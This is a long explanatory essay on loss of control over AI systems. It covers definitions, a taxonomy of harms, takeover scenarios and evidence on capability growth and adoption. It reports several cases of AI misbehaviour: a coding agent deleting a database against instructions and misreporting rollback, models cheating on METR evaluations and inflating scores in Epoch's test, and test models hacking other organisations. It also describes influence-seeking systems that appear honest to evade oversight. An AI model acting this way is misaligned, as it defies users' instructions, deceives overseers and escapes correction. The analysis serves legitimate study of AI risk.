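# Loss of control over AI systems: how fast, how understandable and how reversible the harm would be

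## What loss of control means, and three ways to measure the harm

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report summarises research on general-purpose AI, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the concern in the early decades of computing. Experts still disagree widely about it. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

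People could lose control of AI systems in an abrupt takeover, or gradually, through many small transfers of decisions with no single decisive event. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, put rapid self-exfiltration, in which an AI system copies itself out of its developer's computers, at one end of this range and gradual disempowerment at the other. People would have little time to respond to a takeover. They might have years to respond to a gradual loss, but they may not recognise it, or may recognise it only when they can no longer reverse it.

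### Agents, misalignment, and active and passive loss

Much of the concern is about AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still has to act on it, whereas an agent may already have acted.

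One reason agents go wrong is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues' Safety Report describes two ways it arises. Developers may set a goal that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. A system may also learn the wrong thing from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

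Misalignment alone is not loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that safety measures may keep a misaligned system under control, and that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable.

Loss of control is active when the AI system works against human oversight, for instance by concealing what it does or resisting shutdown. It is passive when people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Uuk and colleagues trace the passive kind to competitive pressure and strong trust in AI decisions. People delegate, the decisions grow more complex or opaque, and eventually intervention becomes impractical. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 14 practitioners from fields such as AI security and digital investigation, describes how this happens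 inside an institution. As agents prove useful, operators review their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over authority they never meant to give. Alignment is a weaker guarantee against passive loss, because a system may do what its developers intend while its users lose the ability to check it or manage without it.

Loss of control can be active or passive, depending on how control disappears, and abrupt or gradual, depending on how long that takes. If an AI system quietly gathered money and computing power over several years, the loss would be both active and gradual.

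Research has focused mainly on active loss of control. The Safety Report's loss-of-control section covers only active scenarios, though a separate section on human autonomy covers some passive ones. Uuk and colleagues also exclude passive loss of control from their review of 19 experimental studies. They conclude that the evidence makes active loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's strength and direction, not an estimate of probability.

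### Two definitions and a deleted database

The term now helps define developers' legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of frontier AI should identify and report (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). In the EU, developers can choose to follow the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI to meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of four risks that developers who follow the Code must always assess.

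The Code's definition is looser than the Safety Report's because it doesn't require the loss to be lasting or harmful. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct ...".

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, although its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. The agent wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand, Fortune (2025) reported. Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research use this incident to compare the two definitions. Lemkin could not reliably direct the agent, so the Code's definition, read literally, covers what happened. The Safety Report's definition does not, because regaining control was simple.

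They were working from the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, where the criterion was "no clear path to regaining control", and they asked whether that included cases in which people can regain control, but only with great difficulty and expense. The 2026 edition includes these cases, since it is now enough that regaining control is "extremely costly". The Singapore Consensus of July 2026 keeps the older phrase, so it remains ambiguous.

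Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters of the Code meant loss of control to include deleted databases. Their better argument is that the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. They also argue that no concrete scenario in the literature describes an outcome as small as a deleted database. This argument is weaker because people who write about loss of control tend to pick large disasters, and their choice is a poor guide to what a regulator meant.

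The loose wording can still be defended, because developers use the Code to look for risks in advance, and a criterion that applied only once control was nearly unrecoverable would come too late to help them. But the Code's definition has a different weakness when control is lost gradually. It concerns people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and the causes listed beside it, such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking, are all properties or actions of AI systems. It can therefore miss the case of an organisation that is able to shut down every model it runs but doesn't dare to, because nobody is left who can do the work.

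### Degrees of loss of control

The harm from losing control of an AI system could be as small as a database that has to be restored or as large as human extinction. Stix and colleagues built a taxonomy of the events in between, judging them on two properties. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to keep the AI system from doing further damage and to interrupt the harmful process it has started.

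| Degree | Description | Economic cost | Scenarios plotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain | Below $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | From $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, notably human extinction | About $550 trillion | 4 |

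The team reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. Forty scenarios in these works included a detailed causal account and fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control from governance documents. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. Half of these estimates came from existing figures for the same or a similar disaster, and the other half from the team's own rough calculations.

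The 12 costs run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so the team converted them to a logarithmic score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Each tenfold rise in cost adds about 7 points. The floor for bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. The dollar figure is the threshold the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to count a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The lowest-cost plotted scenario scores 71. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes the taxonomy as "approximate rather than numerically sharp".

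A more serious limit is that the graph plots one measurement on both axes. Few scenarios in the literature give any detail about persistence, so Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for persistence as for severity, which puts every point on the diagonal. They defend this with evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more. That evidence supports a correlation, but a single cost figure cannot distinguish an enormous disaster that people halt quickly from a modest harm that nobody can halt. Uuk and colleagues summarise bounded loss of control as high severity with low persistence, a combination the graph could not show, though Stix and colleagues describe events in this class as difficult to contain.

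The taxonomy also leaves out gradual disempowerment, a process described by Jan Kulveit and colleagues in 2025 in which AI systems gain more and more economic, cultural and political influence. Stix and colleagues excluded it because of its "uncertain nature". Their method needs an outcome definite enough to price. They also warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", with no clear date on which control was lost. Such a case would stay near zero on a scale of costs until the damage appeared.

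### Speed, comprehensibility and reversibility

Severity describes how bad the outcome is. Whether people can still correct a harmful process depends on three other things: how fast the harm happens, how understandable it is and how reversible it is. These apply to a pandemic or a market crash as much as to AI.

Speed is how fast the harm grows. For a harm that grows faster as it gets larger, the natural unit is the doubling time, the time it takes to double in size. A harm that doubles every week grows about 1,000-fold in ten weeks, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow that much. For the many harms that do not grow this way, a more useful measure is the time from the first failure to the point of no return, after which people can no longer regain control without unbearable sacrifices.

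Comprehensibility is how well the people able to act can tell, from the evidence they have, what is going wrong and why. An outside expert's understanding counts only once someone with authority listens. Knowing what has happened is easier than knowing why. Lemkin could see that his database was gone, but the agent's account of his options was wrong, and he could not tell whether the agent had made it up or lacked the information. A workable test for any catastrophe is whether the person in charge could have correctly identified the failing part and the cause on a given date.

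Reversibility is whether people can stop the harmful process, regain control and repair the damage. Each of these requires its own amount of time and money. Stix and colleagues compare stopping the process to interrupting a row of falling dominoes, and repairing the damage to standing the fallen ones up again. Their measure of persistence covers only stopping the process. Regaining control is a separate step, because people who halt a process may still be unable to run it.

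Two of the three measures resemble traits that the Code lists as contributing to a systemic risk: "high velocity", where harm may outpace mitigations, and changes that are difficult or impossible to reverse. The Code lists no trait that corresponds to comprehensibility, but it includes a lack of explainability among the sources of risk.

### An invented example: the welfare office

Suppose a welfare office with 60 caseworkers decides 2,000 claims a week. It brings in AI agents to draft the decisions, and at first a caseworker reads every draft. The drafts are good, and after a year the caseworkers read only one in twenty. Over the next four years the office does not replace caseworkers who leave, until eight remain. Then the agents begin to misread irregular earnings, and 3,000 people with seasonal jobs get $200 a month too little. Nobody notices the pattern for fourteen months, because each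 claimant knows only that their own payment has fallen, and the director sees only averages, in which 3,000 cases do not stand out.

The director can stop the wrong payments in a day by withdrawing the agents' authority to decide and restoring the amounts the 3,000 received before the error.

Regaining control takes years. Eight caseworkers who each decide 35 claims a week can decide 280 between them. That leaves 1,720 undecided each week, so the backlog reaches 17,200 after ten weeks. New recruits need perhaps two years before they can judge a hard case, and there are few experienced people to teach them. The director will probably switch the agents back on long before then, with a correction for seasonal earnings but no more capacity to check them than before.

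The office can pay back the missing $8.4 million within months, but it cannot give a family back the flat they lost in the eighth month or undo an illness that a claimant left untreated to save money.

On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, $8.4 million scores 47 for severity and 47 for persistence, well within "deviation", the class of events that are relatively easy to contain. That describes the payments fairly but not the staffing. This is also not loss of control by the Safety Report's definition, because the director can overrule the agents and borrow caseworkers from the next town. But if every office in the country had let its caseworkers go over the same four years, no town would have any to lend, and switching off the agents would leave new claimants across the country with no one to decide their claims.

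## How long a loss of control could take

In the invented welfare office, the agents could draft good decisions from the start, but the office took five years to hand the decisions over to them. When the agents began to misread irregular earnings, the harm came with the next payment.

How long a loss of control would take depends on the same three speeds: how fast AI abilities grow, how fast people hand decisions to AI systems, and how fast harm follows once something goes wrong. Authors who disagree about timing are sometimes each describing a different one of these speeds.

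The word "gradual" adds to the confusion because it describes the size of the steps, not how long they take in total. A company could transfer control to AI systems in a hundred small steps over thirty years or over eighteen months.

### Fast and slow transitions

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, measure the "speed of takeoff" by how long it takes to get from the first AI system with roughly human-level abilities to one that far exceeds people in almost all areas. A fast takeoff takes months, weeks or days, and a slow one takes years or decades.

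Another proposed end point is a world in which AI systems do almost all economically productive work. This end point measures how much work people have handed over to AI, whereas superhuman ability measures what AI can do. Many years could separate the two, because hospitals, courts and factories would have to reorganise around a superhuman system before it did most of their work.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff is safer. Researchers would know what kind of system they had to make safe, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society as the danger came to look imminent, which might increase the amount of safety work hundreds of times. Several developers would probably have comparable systems, so the failure of one would matter less, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord are unsure whether that is good overall.

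They advise pushing for a slow takeoff wherever possible, but aiming today's safety research at a fast one, because few other people would have time to work on it. They also warn that safety researchers may encourage someone to build an AI system that designs its own more capable successor (recursive self-improvement) if they keep drawing attention to the power of this process.

The expectation that concern would spread has been fairly accurate. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few weeks of data are not enough to show whether concern on this scale slows anything.

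### Seven takeover scenarios

Several researchers have described AI takeovers in enough detail to compare. In the classic version, familiar from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a single system suddenly outgrows all human ability. Paul Christiano (2019), an AI alignment researcher, described two slower routes in *What failure looks like* and later added a third. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, described two scenarios about automated economies, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described one about a race with a single winner.

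The table sorts these scenarios by whether abilities increase suddenly, how many systems take part, and whether developers set the wrong goal or the system learned one.

| Scenario | Sudden jump in ability | Systems | Misalignment | When people can no longer regain control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One | Either kind | Once the system has improved itself far beyond human ability |
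| Flash economy (Critch) | Yes, within months | Several | Wrong goal set | By the second year |
| What failure looks like, part 1 (Christiano) | No | Many | Wrong goal set | No identifiable moment |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | No | Many | Wrong goal set | Once the systems can control what their overseers see |
| Production web (Critch) | No | Many | Wrong goal set: output alone | Once people cannot stop the systems from using up vital resources |
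| What failure looks like, part 2 (Christiano) | No | Many | Wrong goal learned | During a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack |
| Soft takeoff (Kokotajlo) | No | One pulls ahead of many | Either kind | Once the leader can defeat all opposition |

People usually call the first two scenarios fast and the other five slow, based on whether they involve a jump, meaning progress much faster than past trends would suggest. These labels are a poor guide to how long a scenario takes. The slow scenarios have no minimum length, and a fast one can take more than a year to reach the point of no return. In the flash economy, for example, several systems become superintelligent within months and each takes over an industry. The first year looks wonderful, with free housing and food for a large part of humanity. By the second year, everyone depends on the machine economy, and its factories are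 too well defended for anyone to shut them. People die only later, when farmland, drinking water and oxygen run short.

The two groups of scenarios also depend on different assumptions. In a sudden takeover, a system starts with almost nothing and overpowers the world, so it needs extraordinary abilities. Someone who doubts that AI abilities will leap suddenly has reason to doubt these scenarios. In the slower scenarios, people give the systems power, and in part 1 of *What failure looks like* the systems never have to seize anything. These scenarios assume that companies and governments keep deploying AI for years while warning signs accumulate, and the usual explanation is competition. People who expect institutions to react to visible accidents have reason to doubt this assumption.

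In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance how an existential catastrophe from AI would come about, if one happened. On average, respondents gave 16% to the sudden superintelligence scenario and about twice as much to the two gradual scenarios in *What failure looks like* (18% to part 1 and 16% to part 2). They gave the rest to war, misuse and other causes. They answered before today's AI agents existed.

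### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks by their causes. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently cripples it. In an accumulative risk, a long series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until a shock triggers an irreversible collapse.

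On the decisive path, a superintelligent system has access to every critical infrastructure. Its actions cascade through all of society at once, and each success strengthens its position. On the accumulative path, only some infrastructures depend on critical AI systems, and the damage starts locally and grows because economic, political and technical changes feed back into one another.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a story set in 2035:

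1. People can hardly tell deepfakes from real recordings, and propagandists use them to sway elections and stir up unrest.
2. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to design deadlier pathogens.
3. Governments of all kinds adopt mass surveillance. Citizens censor themselves and lose trust in the media and public institutions.
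4. AI-designed financial products that few people understand, along with automated trading, make markets unstable.
5. A coordinated cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. The weakened markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation hinder the effort to restore order, and faults in AI systems disrupt healthcare and communications.
6. Governments struggling with crises at home cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

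The first four steps could take a decade, while the blackout and the crash might take days. Anyone who used the early years to predict the pace of the last step would greatly underestimate it.

The story is broader than loss of control as the Safety Report defines it, because criminals and governments direct many of the AI systems in it. But the same pattern of slow weakening followed by rapid failure could also occur with systems that nobody directs.

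One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption now spreads quickly, but most societies recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that recovery is impossible.

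The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms, which would make the hypothesis useless for assessing risk. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity a strength, because it draws attention to links between problems that people usually study separately, and proposes computer simulations to work out those links. Until someone builds good simulations, the objection still holds for timing, because the hypothesis includes a threshold that Kasirzadeh leaves others to locate.

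### Christiano and Shulman on the last year

In part 1 of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, people lose the ability to steer society as AI systems get better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A writer at Vox took this to mean that humanity would become irrelevant without a violent takeover. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, objected in the comments that Christiano's phrasing invited this reading. Shulman thought that AI systems would end up controlling military force and that people could not fight back even if they united.

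Christiano largely agreed about the eventual outcome. He had concentrated on the earlier period because people could still do something then. He also expected that period to be short, because he thought AI capable of causing a catastrophe would arrive only shortly before technology began to accelerate explosively. He wrote that if AI systems had enclosed the sun to harvest its energy by 2050, it was not clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049.

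Later in the exchange, Christiano roughly estimated the time between things going badly wrong and an open takeover as "perhaps you have O(year)", meaning on the order of a year, which could be a few months or a few years. He thought it depended mostly on how early alignment goes wrong. The estimate applies only if alignment fails, and his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He thought the most likely failures were near misses, in which people had built AI systems that avoid obvious harm and help defend against other AI systems.

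Shulman doubted that such an in-between state could last. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely undo earlier damage such as the manipulation caused by Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo things, the result would be a near-total loss of control. He allowed one exception, a world divided among several centres of power. AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI systems, and AI-controlled and human-controlled states might then coexist.

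Shulman's argument is persuasive if AI abilities are growing explosively, because a small advantage for either side would soon become a large one. It is weaker if abilities grow slowly. The director of the welfare office could switch the agents off but leaves them on, because claimants would otherwise wait months for a decision. An office could stay like that for many years, with control neither restored nor wholly lost. How long this in-between state lasts therefore depends a great deal on how fast abilities grow.

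### How fast AI abilities are growing

One common measure of an AI agent's ability is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. From 2019 to early 2025, this length doubled about every seven months.

The measure has since become hard to use. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the result was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

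For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. It attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

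METR called the estimate very uncertain and said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

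Anthropic's employees gave a far higher estimate in informal polls, saying the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster worker does not make a whole company faster by the same factor. An engineer who writes code twelve times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

A doubled pace could be a one-time increase or the start of a continuing acceleration. Suppose the next stage of AI development would have taken ten years at the old pace. It would take five years at a steady double pace, but a little over two if the pace started at double and then doubled again every year.

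METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz favors a shorter timeline, writing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

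A test by the research group Epoch AI suggests otherwise. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new training technique. The group compared the results with a human-invented technique from a recent paper, unknown to both models, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for the slower training its method required, and seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

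Both models nevertheless reported better results than they had earned. They repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, and transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, still did not fully match it.

The two findings are compatible because METR measured how much AI speeds up a company full of human researchers, while Epoch AI measured what AI can do without them. Together they suggest that in the autumn of 2026 AI helped AI researchers a great deal but was a poor replacement for them. One test with one target technique cannot show how long that will last, and Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

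The public also learns late how fast AI abilities are advancing. Anthropic's earlier published figure for the speed-up was 1.7 times, and METR's is higher because it includes models that the company had not released. METR also found that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

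### How fast people hand over decisions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for a slow handover in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish three stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve in months, but adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

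Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers, which took decades. Where mistakes can kill people, caution slows adoption further. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a sepsis prediction tool that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.

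Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI system would have to succeed at minor tasks before anyone gave it power over important ones. If they are right, a gradual loss of control would take long enough for people to see failures, write rules and train staff. A survey from August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most used it rarely and that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

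Spending has grown very quickly since then. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the frontier AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The doubling time follows from the yearly growth factor:

doubling time in months = 12 × log(2) / log(growth factor)

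It fell from about 7 months in 2024 to 5 in 2025 and 4 in early 2026. Nothing similar happened with electrification, and one likely reason is that people can use AI on computers they already own.

The acceleration comes partly from adding two companies together. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share increased, even with no change in either company's own rate. Eightfold growth also cannot last long, because three years of it would multiply revenue by 512. Revenue is also only a rough guide to how much decision-making people have handed to AI. A court that lets an AI system draft its judgments adds very little revenue compared with a software firm that runs ten times as many coding agents.

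The quality of AI systems' work still limits how much people can sensibly hand over to them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work in November 2026. None of them, including the two that led its capability index, met the standard it expects of employees. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor, though organisations do not always wait for work as good as an employee's. A manager with a backlog may accept worse work at a hundredth of the cost.

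Requiring AI systems to earn trust slows the handover, but it does not guarantee that anyone keeps checking afterwards. The caseworkers in the welfare office stopped reading the agents' drafts because the agents had done well on ordinary claims.

On balance, the evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view for hospitals, courts and public administration, where a handover across a whole country could easily take decades. It supports their view much less for software and AI research, because AI developers are the first users of their own models and need nobody's approval to use a new model to help develop the next one.

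### Harm that needs no wide adoption

Slow adoption delays only the harms that depend on adoption. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. OpenAI disclosed an intrusion into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. One of the models involved was still in internal testing, before any customer had adopted it or any institution had let it make a decision.

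Amodei warned of harm of this kind in September 2026. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, he said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Counted from his essay of 12 September, that period ends between March and September 2027. The warning is conditional, and saying that agents might be able to do this is weaker than predicting that they will. Such a takeover would also be abrupt, even if the abilities behind it had grown without any sudden jump.

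This is one executive's judgement, and other experts are much less definite. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which came out before the summer's incidents, found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable a loss of control. It called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". The Korea Times notes that there is no widely accepted estimate of how soon such a catastrophe might happen.

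Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this kind of warning by arguing that breaking into a server is far from having power over the world's networks. Attackers also face defenders who can use AI, for instance to find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. They recommend building resilience, so that society can absorb attacks whatever their source. The July incidents partly fit this view, since people had switched off some of the models' safeguards for the tests and the damage stayed limited.

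But the reply depends on defenders adopting AI quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument is mainly that adoption is slow. A hospital or water company that needs ten years to start using AI in its daily work may need nearly as long to use it in its defences, and an attacking agent does not have to wait for either.

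## Whether people would understand what was happening

A loss of control that takes years leaves time for correction, but that time helps only if someone with the power to act can tell what is going wrong. People can have the evidence in front of them and still miss the problem. If the caseworkers in the invented welfare office still read one draft in twenty, they read about 150 of the 3,000 wrong decisions during the fourteen months in which nobody noticed a pattern.

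Understanding could fail in four ways:

- The figures people watch keep improving while the thing they care about gets worse.
- AI systems work too fast, and produce too much, for anyone to follow.
- People depend on AI systems to tell them what other AI systems are doing.
- Most people are getting richer, so few of them ask who is making the decisions.

Horvitz and West wrote a 2026 editorial in *Science* about AI that people understand less and less. Paul Christiano's 2019 account of how things could go wrong also centred on failing human understanding.

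### Christiano's slow failure: goals that are easy to measure

Part 1 of *What failure looks like* starts by contrasting persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. A campaign trying to persuade him can test many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping him decide is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano lists similar pairs, such as reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper versus increasing their real control over resources.

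Machine learning is strongest where there is a quick result to aim for, because it can search through an enormous number of strategies and keep whatever scores well. To use it for anything else, people need a proxy measure, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for what they care about. From there the argument has five steps:

1. Companies, police forces and governments give AI systems proxies to improve, such as profit, complaints or approval.
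2. The proxies and the real aims come apart. Suppressing complaints turns out to be easier than preventing crime. Advisers convince investors that their money is changing the world when it is changing nothing.
3. People notice, choose better proxies and forbid the worst abuses. Christiano expects this to work for a while.
4. The whole system becomes so complex that people can no longer repair the proxies by their own reasoning. They hand that job to AI as well, and judge the results by yet another easy measure.
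5. Large reforms now run into millions of AI systems, each pursuing a simple goal that the reform would obstruct. People gradually lose any real ability to steer society.

People may never agree that things have gone wrong. Much of the public would vaguely sense it and may demand reform, but their demands would be poorly targeted. Experts would disagree in good faith, because people really would be getting richer for a while, and the AI systems' behavior would look much like corporate lobbying or a manager putting his own interests before the owners'.

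Nearly all of this harm depends on people not understanding what is happening. A police chief who could see that complaints had fallen only because her systems were hiding them could stop using complaints as a measure. The exception is harm driven by competition, since Christiano expects a country that slows AI down to fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. A government might therefore understand the problem and still carry on.

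The fourth step is the most open to dispute. People relied on bad proxies long before AI, as when schools taught to the test, and auditors, journalists and courts have exposed many of them. Christiano gives a reason why this kind of correction might stop working but no evidence of when it would. Someone who expects people with AI assistance to keep spotting bad proxies can accept the first three steps and reject the rest.

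User ratings can already be a misleading proxy for how helpful an AI system is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI systems for patterns of disempowerment, in which users' beliefs, values or actions drift away from reality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that users rated these conversations favourably. A developer that used ratings to measure helpfulness would therefore count them as successes. This is a small-scale example of the second step, far short of a society losing its direction.

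### Christiano's later breakdown: systems that seek influence

Part 2 of the essay concerns systems that learn the wrong goal. Some things tend to expand their own influence, such as living organisms, corrupt bureaucracies and companies obsessed with growth. Training tries out a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps those that perform well. An AI system that sought influence would perform well too, because systems that perform well get deployed and trusted. Its score would look the same as the score of a system that simply did its job.

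Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He was worried because many goals would make influence useful to a system, while few would match what developers intend. He was partly reassured because training changes a system gradually, so the system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

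AI systems that seek influence would be hard to remove once they had appeared. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Anyone searching for the bad systems has to understand more than those systems do. When people no longer understand enough, they have to automate the search, and the AI doing the searching has the same incentive to seem honest.

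In Christiano's scenario, the systems at first make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People broadly grasp the danger but cannot tell how large it is, and the remedies are expensive, so they wait for a clear warning. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

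Eventually society depends so heavily on these systems that it could not recover if many of them failed at once. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then sets off a cascade of failures. In a quieter ending, a military commander gives an order and nothing happens. He tries to respond, but he can only do so through the same institutions, which ignore him again.

In this story, lack of understanding is harmful mainly in the early years, when people could still find and remove the dangerous systems. They understand the danger in general during those years, but not the details they would need to act. By the end, understanding hardly matters, because the commander can see that he has lost control but is not helped by knowing it.

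### When approval becomes routine

Companies and lawmakers rely heavily on human approval to control AI agents. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and many agents ask their users for permission as they work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this oversight wears out the people who provide it. A user who has approved forty harmless requests is unlikely to read the forty-first carefully, a problem known as approval fatigue.

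The amount of material also makes agents harder to understand. To follow an agent, a user would have to track its reasoning, the tools it picks, the instructions it gives them, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other programs. The agent produces all of this faster than anyone can review it, so people take shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Passi and Singh (2026), drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory in *The Oversight Fallacy*, stress speed because an agent that acts across many systems can turn a small mistake into a cascade of errors.

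Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. People who learn a job while using an AI agent may never acquire the judgement they would need to check its work.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems, and a tired overseer quickly approves fluent, confident summaries. If developers count those approvals as successes, training favours summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even rarer. This could happen without anyone having bad intentions. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a prediction.

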